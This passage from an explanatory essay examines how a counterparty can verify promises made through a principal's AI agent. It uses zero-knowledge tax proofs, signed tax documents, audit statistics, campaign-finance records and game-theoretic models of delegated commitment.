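3. Ana sends θ = r + c × v.
4. The authority checks that h^θ = λ × (Z × g^(−Θ))^c.

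If the total is right, then Z × g^(−500) = h^v, and both sides of the check equal h^(r + cv). If Ana declared only 300, the bracket would equal g^200 × h^v. To pass the check, she would have to write this as a power of h alone, and nobody knows a practical way to do that when the group is large and g and h are well chosen. The authority learns her total but not which addresses make it up.

Ana could still leave out the third address by setting s₃ to 0, and the proof would pass for a total of 300. The second part of the protocol makes those 200 coins harder to spend. When she pays someone from an address, she has to prove to the recipient that she declared it. To make this possible, she also publishes

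lᵢ = yᵢ^(sᵢ) × h^(tᵢ),

where yᵢ is the address's public key and tᵢ is another random number. For a declared address, she can show that lᵢ is yᵢ times a power of h she knows, and that pᵢ is g^(balanceᵢ) times another such power. If she can't, the recipient has reason to suspect tax evasion.

This would be of limited use to Ben because the authority would learn how much digital money Ana holds on one day, but not what she earned or gave away during the year. The protocol covers coins on a ledger and leaves out her salary, her bank account and the rest of a filed return. It is also only a design. Karakostas and Kiayias think a single country could adopt it for its own digital currency, but that using it for Bitcoin worldwide would require tax authorities everywhere to cooperate, which they consider infeasible for now.

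A proof about receipts would be closer to what Ana and Ben need. If charities signed their receipts, Ana could file a proof that they add up to the amount she deducts, without showing the receipts themselves. The authority could check the proof automatically, without collecting the names of the charities she supports, and would then have better grounds for signing the figure. No tax authority is known to accept a zero-knowledge proof with a return, though a small trial could easily have gone unnoticed.

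### What tax authorities provide now

No tax authority is known to issue complete return data signed in the form zkTax needs, though some provide parts of it.

In the United States, taxpayers can see their adjusted gross income in an online account, according to the IRS (2026). They can also get transcripts, which are official summaries of their tax records. Newsroom America's *IRS Marks 10 Years of Individual Online Account* (2026) puts the number of accounts at nearly 38 million, 34% more than a year before. But if Ana downloads a transcript and forwards it to Ben, he needs a way to tell whether she edited it.

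The IRS has solved this problem for one document, the tax compliance report, which it launched in August 2026 with a digital certificate inside the PDF (IRS, 2026). A lender or employer can confirm that the file is authentic by opening the original in Adobe Reader. According to the IRS's *Tax compliance report*, a screenshot or a "Print to PDF" copy doesn't count. The report lists someone's filing history, overdue returns and unpaid tax but leaves out their income, so Ben could use it to check that Ana files her returns, but not to test clause (a). It shows that the IRS can sign documents on demand for people to share. A similar file with Ana's income and gifts would provide most of what zkTax needs, though the circuit would have to support whatever signature method the IRS uses.

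Taxpayers can also let someone else see their records, for example by approving a tax professional's request in their online account. An IRS manual describes a form people can use to let an enrolled government agency receive the result of a compliance check. The French tax authority, DGFiP, has built an interface for passing income-tax data to other bodies, which it describes in *Présentation de l’API Impôt particulier*. These arrangements serve professionals and public offices. Ben is neither, so Ana would have to find a professional whose word he accepts.

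France's tax authority, DGFiP, comes closer to signed return data with a barcode called 2D-Doc, which it prints on income-tax notices and on the statements people get after declaring their income online. These statements show the taxpayer's reference income and are meant for proving income and expenses to third parties, according to DGFiP's specimen, *Avis de situation déclarative à l’impôt sur le revenu*. The specimen also includes a warning that a false declaration made to obtain a public benefit can lead to two years in prison and a €30,000 fine.

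The barcode contains selected data from the document and a digital signature. According to DGFiP's *Le service de vérification des avis d’impôt sur le revenu évolue* (2023), a landlord, for example, can scan the barcode with a phone app and compare the result with the printed notice. The landlord then enters the tax number and the notice's reference on the authority's website, which confirms whether this is the latest notice for that person. zkTax has no equivalent of the website check, so a file signed in April would still pass after Ana amended her return in July. *Présentation générale du CEV* (2020), from the French banking standards body CFONB, points out that the signed barcode proves who issued the data and that nobody has changed them, but not that they were correct when issued.

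The landlord still sees the whole notice. A circuit could check the barcode's signature without revealing the notice, and the authority would not have to change anything. A developer who calls himself David describes a prototype that does this with an identity document and a salary slip, and proves that the salary covers the rent. For clause (a), the signed part of the barcode would have to include the income, and information about the gifts would probably have to come from another source.

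Digital identity wallets could make such proofs routine. A wallet is an app that stores signed credentials and lets the owner show selected facts from them. TNO (2025), a Dutch research organisation, gives the example of proving to a mortgage lender that one's income is above a threshold. Yivi's *Demo Total year income* describes a credential in the Yivi wallet for a person's total yearly income as recorded by the Dutch tax office. The credential is only for testing, and the issuer's secret key is public, so Ana could issue herself one showing any income. *New open-source toolkit for zero knowledge proofs in e-governance released* describes a toolkit from the Estonian company Cybernetica for writing large zero-knowledge proofs. Cybernetica hopes people will use it to show officials a proof about a document instead of the document, but the toolkit is software for building such services, not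 a service that a tax office runs.

### Proofs without the authority's help

Ana can see her adjusted gross income on the IRS website, so she could try to prove what the website displayed. A recording of her session would not be enough, because her computer holds the same encryption keys as the server and could fabricate the reply. The Web Proofs that Grigor and colleagues used for model providers solve this by involving a notary in the connection. *zkpass accredited investors* describes another version for the IRS site, in which the encrypted traffic passes through an independent validator that checks that it comes from the real website but can't read it. Ana then makes a zero-knowledge proof about the contents.

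Similar services are already available for other countries. Reclaim Protocol's *Verify Income Proof* advertises a proof of taxable income from a logged-in session on India's income tax portal. This is the vendor's own description, so a buyer would want to see an independent test. Like the notary, the validator has to be honest. The proof could also stop working when the tax authority changes its website.

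The figures might also arrive too late. According to the IRS, a newly filed return takes about four to six weeks to appear in the taxpayer's account. If Ana gets an extension and files on 15 October, her figures might not be there until 26 November, after her deadline of 1 November. The agents would have to move the deadline to December or require her to file by mid-September. A preparer who signs the figures on the day of filing would avoid the delay.

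Berke and colleagues suggest e-mail as another source, though only as a less secure stopgap. Many mail servers automatically sign the messages they send, so a circuit can check that a message came from a certain domain and contains a certain amount, while hiding the rest. This would help with Ana's income only if the tax authority e-mailed it to her. The method suits gifts better, because charities often e-mail receipts. If the relief charity's server signed the message confirming her $6,500 gift, she could use that message as the hidden receipt in her proof.

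For a single agreement, Ana and Ben may not need this cryptography. They could choose an accountant they both trust, and Ana could authorise the accountant to see her tax records. The accountant would compare them with the charity's receipt and sign the statement "Ana kept clause (a)". Ben would learn no more than he would from a zero-knowledge proof. However, the accountant would see Ana's whole return and would probably charge for each agreement. If her agent made 50 small agreements a year, the fees could easily exceed what the agreements were worth, whereas the tax service would need to sign her return only once to cover all of them.

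## What a tax return leaves unproven

The accountant and the zero-knowledge proof both start from the figures on Ana's return. Before Ben relies on either, he should keep three claims apart:

- the tax authority received this return;
- the figures on it are true;
- Ana kept the agreement.

A valid proof of the kind Berke and colleagues built shows only that the authority received the return, and only if the authority signed the file. If a preparer signed it instead, Ana could get the signature on one return and file a different one. The IRS sends an electronic notice when it accepts a return, so Ben's agent could require the preparer to include that notice in the signed file, which would take little extra work. But acceptance doesn't mean the IRS has found the figures to be right, and the agency's *Compliance presence* notes that it accepts most returns as filed.

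### How accurate the figures are

The IRS measures misreporting as part of the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and what they pay voluntarily and on time. Its latest projection, for tax year 2022, puts the gap at $696 billion. Of this, $539 billion comes from returns that understate the tax, $94 billion from tax that people declared but didn't pay on time, and $63 billion from people who didn't file.

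Tax returns are much more accurate when someone else also reports the income. Employers report each worker's wages to the IRS and withhold tax from them. Johnson writes in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that people report wages and salaries with 99% accuracy. The misreporting rate is about 55% for income that third parties report little or not at all, which includes some income from sole traders, farms, rents and royalties. *IRS Estimates a $606 Billion Tax Gap for 2022*, by the American budget watchdog CRFB, attributes 47% of the income tax that individuals underreport to such income.

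If Ana's $120,000 is all wages, a 1% error in the income she reports would change the gift she owes by $60. If she instead earns it as a freelance designer and declares only 45% of it, her return shows $54,000, and a gift of $2,700 would satisfy clause (a). Ben would receive a valid proof in both cases.

The 55% is a share of income, not of people, so it doesn't give the odds that a particular freelancer is lying. The evidence is also old, since the 2022 projection relies on audits of returns for 2014 to 2016, which the IRS adjusted to reflect later filing patterns. The IRS planned an update for autumn 2025 but still lists it as delayed. Johnson, who set up a research programme on the subject at the IRS, also wants better measurement of the misreporting that auditors miss.

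The chance of an audit is too low to reassure Ben much. For tax year 2021, the latest year generally too old for a new audit, the IRS audited about 0.2% of returns with income between $100,000 and $200,000, or roughly one in 620. The figure for 2022 is about 0.1% so far. The 2021 rate for people with incomes of $10 million or more was 6.6%.

Audits have since become rarer. Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026) summarises a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax. The IRS started about 329,000 audits of people with incomes up to $400,000 in fiscal year 2024 and 264,000 in 2025. Both Taxgirl and the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections, TIGTA says* give the overall fall as 30%, but Taxgirl's own counts for all incomes imply about 21%. The number of staff who examine returns and collect tax fell by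 more than a third between late 2024 and January 2026.

Automated matching is a better safeguard for wages. In fiscal year 2025, the IRS received 4.5 billion forms from employers, banks and other third parties. It closed 987,460 cases in which a return didn't match them, about twice the number of audits. But charities don't generally send the IRS such forms for cash gifts. If Ana gave $650 and entered $6,500, matching wouldn't catch the difference.

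### Which clauses can rely on a return

Ben should also ask whether a lie that makes Ana appear to keep the agreement would raise or lower her tax. If she had to show a landlord that she earns at least $100,000, overstating her income on the return would usually cost her extra tax. But under clause (a), understating her income or overstating her gifts would lower her tax and also make the test easier to pass.

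At a tax rate of 22%, hiding $1,000 of income saves Ana $220 in tax and $50 in gifts. The agreement therefore adds fairly little to her existing incentive to hide income. The greater danger for Ben is a counterparty who already hides income for tax reasons and therefore also owes less under the agreement.

| What Ana wants to prove | Effect of a helpful lie on her tax | How much the return helps Ben |
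|---|---|---|
| Income of at least $100,000 | Usually raises it | A lot |
| Wages of at most $130,000 | Lowers it | Quite a lot, because her employer reports them too |
| Freelance income of at most $130,000 | Lowers it | Little |
| Gifts of at least $6,000 | Lowers it | Little, without the charity's receipt |
| No gifts to a campaign | None | Not at all |

For wages, the agents could ask for a second source, such as a wage statement signed by the employer, though this would require the employer's cooperation. For freelance income, an accountant could examine Ana's books, but the fee might be too high for a $6,000 gift. Replacing the 5% with a fixed sum of $6,000 would be cheaper, since nobody would need to know her income, but she would owe the same amount after a bad year.

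### Ana's $6,500 on an American return

Even a perfectly honest return can give the wrong answer about clause (a), because tax forms record deductions, and a deduction is not the same as a gift. Suppose Ana's adjusted gross income is $120,000 and she gives the relief charity $6,500 in cash. Her return would show this:

| Tax year and choice | Deduction for the gift | 20 × deduction | At least $120,000? |
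|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, itemised | $6,500 | $130,000 | Yes |
| 2025, standard deduction | None | $0 | No |
| 2026, itemised | $5,900 | $118,000 | No |
| 2026, standard deduction | $1,000 | $20,000 | No |

Ana kept her word in all four cases, but a test on the deduction passes her in only one.

Most Americans take the standard deduction. For a single person it is $15,750 in 2025 and $16,100 in 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Year-End Charitable Planning* (2025). Someone who takes it in 2025 gets no deduction for charitable gifts. From 2026, a single person can also deduct up to $1,000 in cash gifts on top of the standard deduction, which could apply to roughly 90% of taxpayers, according to ConsumerAffairs' *For 2026, a new tax break for people claiming the standard deduction*. Ana would therefore need more than $11,200 in other deductions, such as state taxes and mortgage interest,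 for itemising to save her any tax in 2026.

If Ana does itemise, a tax law from July 2025 lets her deduct only the part of her gifts above a floor of 0.5% of her adjusted gross income. *Charitable Giving After The OBBBA*, by the American law firm Taft, gives the example of someone with an income of $400,000 who donates $20,000, or 5%. The first $2,000 isn't deductible, so the deduction is $18,000, or 4.5%. For Ana, the floor is 0.005 × $120,000 = $600. To pass a 5% test on the deducted amount, she would have to give 5.5% of her income, or $6,600.

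The agents could adjust the test. If D is the deduction and a is adjusted gross income, the gift is D + a/200, and the test becomes

20 × (D + a/200) ≥ a, which simplifies to 200 × D ≥ 9 × a.

Ana passes because 200 × 5,900 is 1,180,000, which is more than 9 × 120,000, or 1,080,000. The formula takes very little computation, but it works only if she itemises and has no deduction carried over from gifts in earlier years. If the final 2026 form has a separate line for gifts before the floor, the circuit should use that line instead.

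Forms also change from year to year, so someone has to check the circuit against each new version. Olivo (2026) reports in *IRS Floats Tax Return Form With Question About Citizenship* that the IRS has released a draft Form 1040 that asks about the filer's citizenship for the first time. This question would give Ana another reason not to show Ben the whole return.

Schedule A leaves out the charity's name, and no formula can supply it. Ana might also use a donor-advised fund, an account that lets a donor put money in now and recommend grants to charities later. If she itemises, she can deduct the money when it enters the fund, even if the relief charity receives nothing that year.

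The timing of donations can also mislead Ben. Leddy reports in *OBBB Charitable Deduction Rules Reshape Giving Strategies* that the new floors are leading some donors to consider "bunching", or giving several years' donations in one year. If Ana gave $19,500 this year and nothing for the next two, she would average $6,500 a year but fail an annual test in the second and third years. The agents could test the three-year total instead, but Ben would have to wait three years for the result.

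The best fix for most of these problems is to prove the gift with a receipt signed by the charity and use the return only for Ana's income. She already needs a written acknowledgement from the charity to deduct a gift of $250 or more. It must state the amount and whether she received anything in exchange, and she must have it by the time she files. For this use, the charity would also have to sign it in a form the circuit can check.

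ConsumerAffairs also describes a case that shows why the deduction is a poor substitute. David and Veronica Durden claimed more than $25,000 in gifts to their church and had the cancelled cheques. The IRS disallowed more than $22,000 because the church's letter didn't say whether they had received anything in return. The Tax Court rejected the church's corrected letter because it came too late. Nobody disputed that the gifts were genuine. If the Durdens had signed an agreement like Ana's, a test based on their final deduction could have put them in breach because the church left a sentence out of its first letter.

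### Campaign gifts and public records

A tax return can't verify that Ana kept clause (b). Americans can't deduct gifts to candidates, parties or campaign committees on their federal return, so she wouldn't report one there. A few states have given small tax credits for political gifts, but a gift wouldn't appear on her state return if she didn't claim the credit. Gifts to individuals aren't deductible either, as the IRS's *Tips for tracking charitable donations* explains, so money she gave her brother to pass on wouldn't appear.

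Public campaign-finance records are more useful. A federal campaign committee has to name everyone who gives it more than $200 in an election cycle, and a party committee has to name everyone who gives it more than $200 in a calendar year. The reports include the donor's address, employer and occupation, and the date and amount of the gift. The Federal Election Commission publishes them in a searchable database. Ben's agent could search it every month at almost no cost, without asking Ana for anything. By 1 November of the following year, the committees should have filed all their regular reports for the tax year.

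Ben can also use the database to check the baseline, Ana's gifts to her side at the last election.

A matching record might belong to another woman with Ana's name in the same city, so Ana should have a chance to contest the match before she loses anything. The agents can reduce this risk by agreeing in advance on the address and employer to search for. A company that wanted to sell such searches would need legal advice, because federal law restricts the commercial use of donors' names from these reports.

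If the search finds nothing, Ben learns much less. Ana could give $150 directly to each of 20 committees, a total of $3,000, and none of them would have to name her. Donations through the large online platforms are easier to find, because a platform that passes earmarked money to a campaign has to identify smaller donors too. State and local campaigns report to other agencies under different rules, so Ben's agent would have to search those records separately.

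Ana could also fund a campaign without her name appearing in the records. Some non-profit advocacy groups spend money on elections but don't usually have to publish their donors' names. She could also give through a company she owns to a group that accepts corporate money, and the group's report would name the company. If she paid her brother back for a donation in his name, both would be breaking federal law, but the record would show only him.

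The agents could redefine clause (b) as "no federal committee's public report for the year names Ana as a donor". Anyone can check this easily, but it permits small direct gifts and gifts through other groups. The agents could add her spouse and any company she controls, but then more people would have to agree. They should probably leave her brother out, because he has every right to give his own money to a campaign.

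### Returns that change or arrive late

A return can also change after Ana has used it. Suppose she is a freelancer who earns $120,000 but leaves out $60,000 when she files in September. She gives the charity $3,000 and uses the return to prove that this is 5% of her income. In December she files an amended return that adds the missing $60,000, and pays the extra tax with interest. Correcting the return wouldn't excuse deliberate fraud, but it gives the IRS less reason to investigate, so the threat of a perjury charge protects Ben less than it seems to.

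To fix this, the tax service would later sign the latest version of the return with the current date, and Ana would prove clause (a) again. The IRS generally has three years from filing to demand more tax, so a check after three years would catch most changes. If Ana's $4,000 deposit stays in escrow until then, she loses about $480 in interest at 4% a year. A check after one year would cost her $160 but miss later amendments.

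Amendments can also be innocent. If a corrected wage statement raises Ana's income to $124,000, she owes the charity $6,200, and the $6,500 she gave still covers it. If it raises her income to $134,000, she owes $6,700, and the agents should let her give the missing $200 within a month instead of treating the shortfall as a breach.

Filing can also take longer than the agents expect. The IRS sometimes postpones deadlines after a natural disaster, occasionally beyond mid-October. Ana could then meet the IRS's deadline and still have no return by 1 November. Her agent could provide a provisional proof from her wage statement and the charity's receipt, and replace it when the return is available. This means paying for two checks, and the provisional one would omit any income from other sources. The extra time should have a limit, or she could avoid the proof indefinitely by never filing.

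### Couples and income abroad

Married couples can file a joint return, which combines their incomes and deductions. Suppose Ana's husband earns $90,000. Their joint income is $210,000, and 5% of that is $10,500, so her $6,500 donation fails the test even though it is more than 5% of her own income. If he gives the charity $10,500 and she gives nothing, the joint return passes.

The agents can make the promise apply to the couple, but then Ana's husband has to agree to it. Filing separately would show her income alone, but it often raises a couple's tax. A signed wage statement and a charity receipt in her name would usually cost less, but the statement would leave out her investment income.

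Income from abroad can make the figure on the return far too low. The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, but people who qualify can exclude some of what they earn from work in another country, up to $132,900 for 2026. If Ana earned her whole $120,000 in Lisbon, her adjusted gross income could be close to zero, and she would owe only the minimum gift. The agents can add the excluded amount back if the tax service signs the form on which she claims the exclusion, though this requires a slightly larger circuit.

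If she isn't an American taxpayer, the agents have to choose an equivalent figure from another country's return. They would also know less about how accurate that figure is, since Johnson says the American estimates should better cover noncompliance involving foreign citizens and businesses.

### When proof becomes easy to demand

All these repairs require more documents from Ana, and as proofs become easier to produce, other people may start asking for them too. Berke and colleagues suggest that if officials could disclose single facts from their returns, refusing might no longer be "necessary or defensible". They present this as an advantage, and for public officials it may well be one. But they also expect people to use the system with landlords and benefits offices, where the person who has to prove something usually has less power than the person who asks.

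Economists argue that voluntary disclosure can stop being voluntary through a process called unravelling. Suppose five people with incomes of $40,000, $60,000, $80,000, $100,000 and $120,000 apply for the same flat. The landlord assumes that each applicant who stays silent earns the average income of the silent group, which is $80,000 at first. The top two therefore prove their incomes. The average of the others is now $60,000, so the person with $80,000 does the same. The average then falls to $50,000, and the person with $60,000 also proves their income. Only the person with $40,000 is still silent, and the landlord can infer that they earn the least.

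A person's failure to offer proof is weaker evidence that they have something to hide when proof is hard to produce or when some people can't provide it. Making proofs easier to produce solves the first problem, but it leaves people without a signed return, such as recent immigrants, worse off, because a landlord may treat them as if they had something to hide.

Small disclosures also add up. A proof that Ana earns at least $100,000 hides the exact figure, but if her income is between zero and $1,024,000, ten well-chosen yes-or-no proofs could narrow it to a $1,000 range. If her agent makes 50 agreements a year and the counterparties share what they learn, her income won't stay private for long.

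The agents can put a complete list of permitted proofs in the agreement, and Ana's agent can keep a record of what it has revealed and refuse requests that would narrow the range too far. Refusing would lose it some deals. For landlords and employers, who can choose another applicant, a legal limit on what they may ask would probably work better than a private agreement, though someone would have to enforce it.

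Clause (b) threatens her privacy the most, because Ben could always ask to see another account and still not rule out a cash gift. It would be better to settle for the public records and a signed declaration.

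## When the principal gives new instructions

Ben can learn what Ana has done from donor records and signed declarations, but these may arrive months after he has given up his own campaign gift. When he makes that decision, he has to rely mostly on what he knows about her agent. Suppose reviewers have read the agent's code, remote attestation has identified the agent as the program that signed, and the code pays the relief charity $6,500 every December. Ben still needs to know whether Ana can cancel the payments.

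### The argument and its premises

The case against relying on the agent has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Ana's agent signs the agreement.
2. Ben relies on what he knows about the agent's program.
3. Ana can change the agent's instructions, replace it or act without it.
4. Therefore, evidence about the agent is not evidence about Ana's conduct.

The first premise is true, but it doesn't release Ana from her promise. Her agent signs for her, so the promise remains hers even if she deletes the agent the next morning. Deleting it only leaves Ben with less information for checking whether she kept the promise.

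Whether the second premise holds depends on the clause and on timing. For clause (a), Ben could ignore the agent and wait for the charity's receipt, which would be equally good evidence if Ana had paid by cheque. But if he has to redirect his own money in June and her gift isn't due until December, her agent's program may be the best evidence he has for six months. For clause (b), he can't wait for a receipt because there will never be one.

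The third premise is true of most agents today, but the conclusion is too strong. Suppose Ben thinks there is a 10% chance that Ana will step in and stop the gift, and a 60% chance that an agent he knows nothing about would pay if she left it alone. He should then be 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% confident that the charity will get the money. Perfect evidence that the agent would pay if left alone would raise this to 90%, a large improvement. Evidence about the agent could not take him past 90%, because the remaining 10% is the chance that Ana stops the gift.

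### Five ways around the agent

How far Ana can depart from the agreement depends on what she does and what the agent controls. In the table, a gate means a system like the Airlock, which holds the money and releases a payment only when given a proof that the payment complies with the agreement.

| What Ana does | What shows, and to whom | Would an attested agent stop it? | Would a gate stop it? |
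|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a secret instruction before signing | Nothing to Ben | Only if the reviewed code ignores such instructions | It blocks a wrong payment, but not a missing one |
| Gives a new instruction afterwards | Nothing to Ben until the receipt fails to arrive | Only if the reviewed code refuses | The same |
| Replaces the agent | A failed attestation, to Ben, if he asks for a new one | No | Yes, for money that only the gate can move |
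| Restores an older copy | A gap in the receipts, to Ben, if he saved a later one | Only if the code checks a counter outside Ana's control | Mostly, because the gate keeps its own records |
| Donates by hand | The payment, to her bank, and to the public if a committee names her | No | No, unless the money is in its custody |

In the first case, Ana tells her agent to agree to 5% and then cancel the gift on 1 December. Ben can't reasonably demand to see all her instructions, because some are legitimately private, such as the most she would give. A developer could split the program in two. One part would read her private instructions and decide which terms to accept. The other would carry out the signed agreement and take no private instructions. The reviewers would then have to check that only the agreement passes from the first part to the second.

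The second case is the same instruction, given in March. Everything Ben learned on the day of signing is still true, but it no longer helps him. The reviewed program could warn him if Ana orders it to break the agreement, though she might shut down the server before the warning gets out. A better design would have the program send him a signed message every week confirming that it has received no such order, so that he can treat a missing message as a warning. Servers also fail for unrelated reasons, so he would get some false alarms.

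If Ana replaces the agent, the new one will fail a new attestation because it lacks the old one's secret key. But Ana could keep the old agent running just to answer Ben, and it would pass every check while the new one handled her money. Ben therefore has to find out whether the attested agent is still running and what it controls.

An older copy of the agent is harder to spot because it runs the same reviewed program. Suppose Ben's agent asks whether Ana's has promised the same gift to anyone else, and the program answers from its memory. Ana saves a copy of that memory before her first deal and restores it before each of the next four. All five counterparties are told "no" because the restored memory has no record of the earlier deals. The usual defence is a counter that Ana can't turn back. The agent raises the counter at every signing, records the new value in its memory, and refuses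 to run if the two differ. Ben can also tell that someone has restored an old copy if he has saved receipt number 40 and the agent later gives its latest as number 31. Whoever hosts a gate could restore an old copy of the gate too, so it needs its own counter.

Donating by hand takes no technical skill and leaves the agent's program and log intact. Ana can break clause (a) in a similar way by emptying her account on 30 November. Her agent will try to pay the charity in December, fail, and sign a receipt that accurately records the failure.

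A gate does better than an attested agent in several of these cases because it holds the money. But it can't make an idle agent pay, so if Ana's agent does nothing, the $6,500 stays where it is unless the contract itself sends it to the charity at the deadline.

### Two programs that read each other

A simple game shows why Ben should care about changes he can't see. Ana and Ben each keep the agreement or break it, and the numbers measure how well each of them does by their own standards, with Ana's first:

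| | Ben keeps | Ben breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Ana keeps | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ana breaks | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Ana gets more by breaking the agreement, whatever Ben does. She gets 5 instead of 3 if he keeps it, and 1 instead of 0 if he breaks it. The same is true for Ben. If they play once and can't bind themselves to keep the agreement, both break it and get 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

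If Ana and Ben send agents to play for them, they face the same problem when choosing their agents. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, treat this choice as a strategic game. Each side designs an agent to serve its own interests, and the result can be bad for everyone. Madmon and Tennenholtz propose mediation to realign the incentives.

Programs, unlike people, can also read each other before they act. In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player submits a program that keeps the agreement if the other program is identical to it and breaks the agreement otherwise. When both players submit this program, the texts match and each player gets 3. If Ana submits anything else, Ben's program breaks the agreement and she gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing only their own program, so this is a Nash equilibrium. It works in a single round, without a court or a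 reputation to protect.

Reading each other's programs makes it possible for both players to keep the agreement but doesn't guarantee it, because two programs that always break it are also in equilibrium. Tennenholtz proves that programs can sustain any feasible result that gives each player at least the payoff the other player can't prevent them from getting, which is 1 here. These results can be unequal. If Ana always keeps the agreement and Ben breaks it at random half the time, she averages 1.5 and he averages 4, and programs that punish any deviation can sustain this result.

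The comparison also requires the two programs to be identical, so one extra space in Ben's copy would make both programs break the agreement. Agents from two different companies would never match, so Ana and Ben would need both agents to run the same short program for this one agreement.

The equilibrium depends on Ana being unable to swap her program after the comparison, and on someone carrying out what the programs choose. Tennenholtz notes that the computer running the programs need not be the authority that executes their choices. If Ana submits the matching program, waits until Ben's program has chosen to keep the agreement, and then swaps in one that breaks it, she gets 5 and he gets 0. She could get the same result by using her banking app to override her program's choice. If Ben expects her to do either, he breaks the agreement too, and they are back to 1 each.

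Ben doesn't need to be certain of catching her. Suppose he notices a swap with probability p while he can still withdraw. Ana then expects

5 × (1 − p) + 1 × p = 5 − 4p

from swapping, which is less than the 3 she gets by keeping if p is more than one half. The threshold comes from invented payoffs, but the timing matters in any version. A check that catches most swaps in May is worth more to Ben than one that catches all of them in January, when his money has gone.

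### Sending someone who can't give way

Economists studied this problem long before software agents existed. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argues that negotiators can gain by limiting their own freedom. They can send an agent whose instructions are difficult or impossible to change, as long as the other side can see this. The agent can be a messenger if the principal is too far away to send new orders in time. Negotiators can also send an agent with its own interests. An insurance company can more convincingly threaten to go to court than the driver it insures, because it has to protect its reputation for future accidents.

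Ana can reach her AI agent in a second, unlike a distant messenger, so her instructions will be hard to change only if somebody builds an obstacle. Her agent probably has nothing of its own at stake either, though a company that runs a million agents may care whether people trust the agents' signatures.

It also matters who can release someone from a commitment. Schelling imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and makes a binding $5,000 bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000. The bet is meant to leave the seller no choice but to accept $16,000, but the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to call it off. A promise, by contrast, is made to the other side, and only the other side can release the person who made it. Ana's agent could follow this principle by accepting an order to cancel the gift only if Ben's agent has also signed it.

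One of Schelling's examples closely resembles Ana and Ben's agreement. Two parties would each send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other did, but each is tempted to cheat if the other pays first. He suggests dividing the money into small contributions, so that neither party risks more than one of them. Ana could pay about $540 a month instead of $6,500 in December, with Ben paying his share on the same days. If she told her agent to stop in May, Ben would have made at most one payment that she hadn't matched. The last payment is less secure because no other payment follows it. The method also helps little with clause (b), since Ben can't see each month whether Ana has stayed out of the campaign.

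### Hidden contracts and new ones

Later economists built models in which each player hires a delegate under a contract that sets the delegate's pay. For an AI agent, the program and its instructions take the place of the contract. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) shows that when the contracts are common knowledge, delegation can make any Pareto-optimal outcome the game's only subgame-perfect equilibrium. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse, and an equilibrium is subgame-perfect if no player would gain by changing plans at any stage. Both sides keeping the agreement is a Pareto-optimal outcome, so suitable contracts, unlike the programs that compare texts, can rule out the equilibrium in which both sides break it.

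Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, considers contracts that the other side can't see. He assumes that everyone knows some contract would solve the usual problems between principal and delegate, and that the two have the same preferences over income and effort. Under these conditions, hidden contracts don't commit anyone. The Nash equilibrium outcomes are the same as without delegates, so in Ana and Ben's game both would break the agreement.

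Katz expects these conditions to fail in most real cases. A term that the principal wrote for another reason, such as sharing risk with the delegate, may then also commit the delegate. Similarly, a company could bar all its AI agents from making political payments to avoid trouble with election law. Ben could then count on that rule for anything Ana does through her agent, even though the company didn't write it for him.

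Economists would call Ana's new instructions a renegotiation. *Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2008) explains why this is so damaging. A commitment matters only if it would lead the delegate to do something the principal won't want when the time comes. At that point, the principal and the delegate would both gain from a new contract. If they can write one freely, the delegate will always do what the principal then wants, and the other side can foresee this.

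Their bargaining example shows how a commitment can survive. Suppose a proposer can divide $3 in two ways, either $2 for himself and $1 for the responder, or the reverse. If she refuses, both get nothing. Since she would accept $1, he offers $1. Now she hires a delegate to answer for her. The delegate receives her share, but has to pay her $2 after accepting an offer and $0.50 after refusing one:

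| Offer to the responder | Delegate's result if it accepts | Delegate's result if it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1 − 2 = −$1 | −$0.50 |
| $2 | 2 − 2 = $0 | −$0.50 |

The delegate refuses the low offer and accepts the high one, so a proposer who expects this contract offers $2.

Suppose the proposer offers $1 anyway. The responder and her delegate would now both gain from a new contract under which the delegate accepts the offer and pays her $0.75. But she can't see which offer the proposer made. If it was $2, she would get $2 under the old contract, so she suspects her delegate of trying to cheat her. She rejects the new contract, so the commitment holds and the low offer fails.

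This kind of ignorance isn't always enough to preserve a commitment. In another example from Gerratana and Koçkesen, the delegate can suggest new terms that are better for the principal whatever the other side did. The principal accepts them, so the commitment fails.

Gerratana and Koçkesen also cite earlier models in which commitments can survive because one party to the contract has private information, or because principal and delegate can't compensate each other with money. Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995), in *Competing Vertical Structures*, study contracts that principals announce publicly and can then renegotiate in secret. Whether the announcement still commits anyone depends on how each delegate's best action changes with the other's, and on whether the other side's actions help or hurt the principal.

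Sometimes only part of a commitment survives renegotiation. Gerratana and Kockesen (2015), in *Commitment without reputation*, work out which third-party contracts still hold when nobody can promise not to renegotiate. In an example in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts under Asymmetric Information*, a firm wants to deter a competitor by committing to fight it. The firm can't commit to fighting in all circumstances, because it would renegotiate whenever a fight would cost it the most.

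*Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* examines two firms whose owners can renegotiate their managers' contracts, but only before the contracts become common knowledge. The contracts keep their strategic value and can even support the highest joint profit. Likewise, Ana could rewrite her agent's instructions as often as she liked before signing, as long as Ben saw the final version and she couldn't change it afterwards.

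The more loyal Ana's agent is to her, the less Ben can rely on it once she changes her mind. In the bargaining example, the commitment held because the responder and her delegate had different interests and she couldn't trust what it told her. An agent that reports everything to Ana and has no interests of its own gives her no such reason to turn down a better plan.

### Agents without principals, and principals without a court

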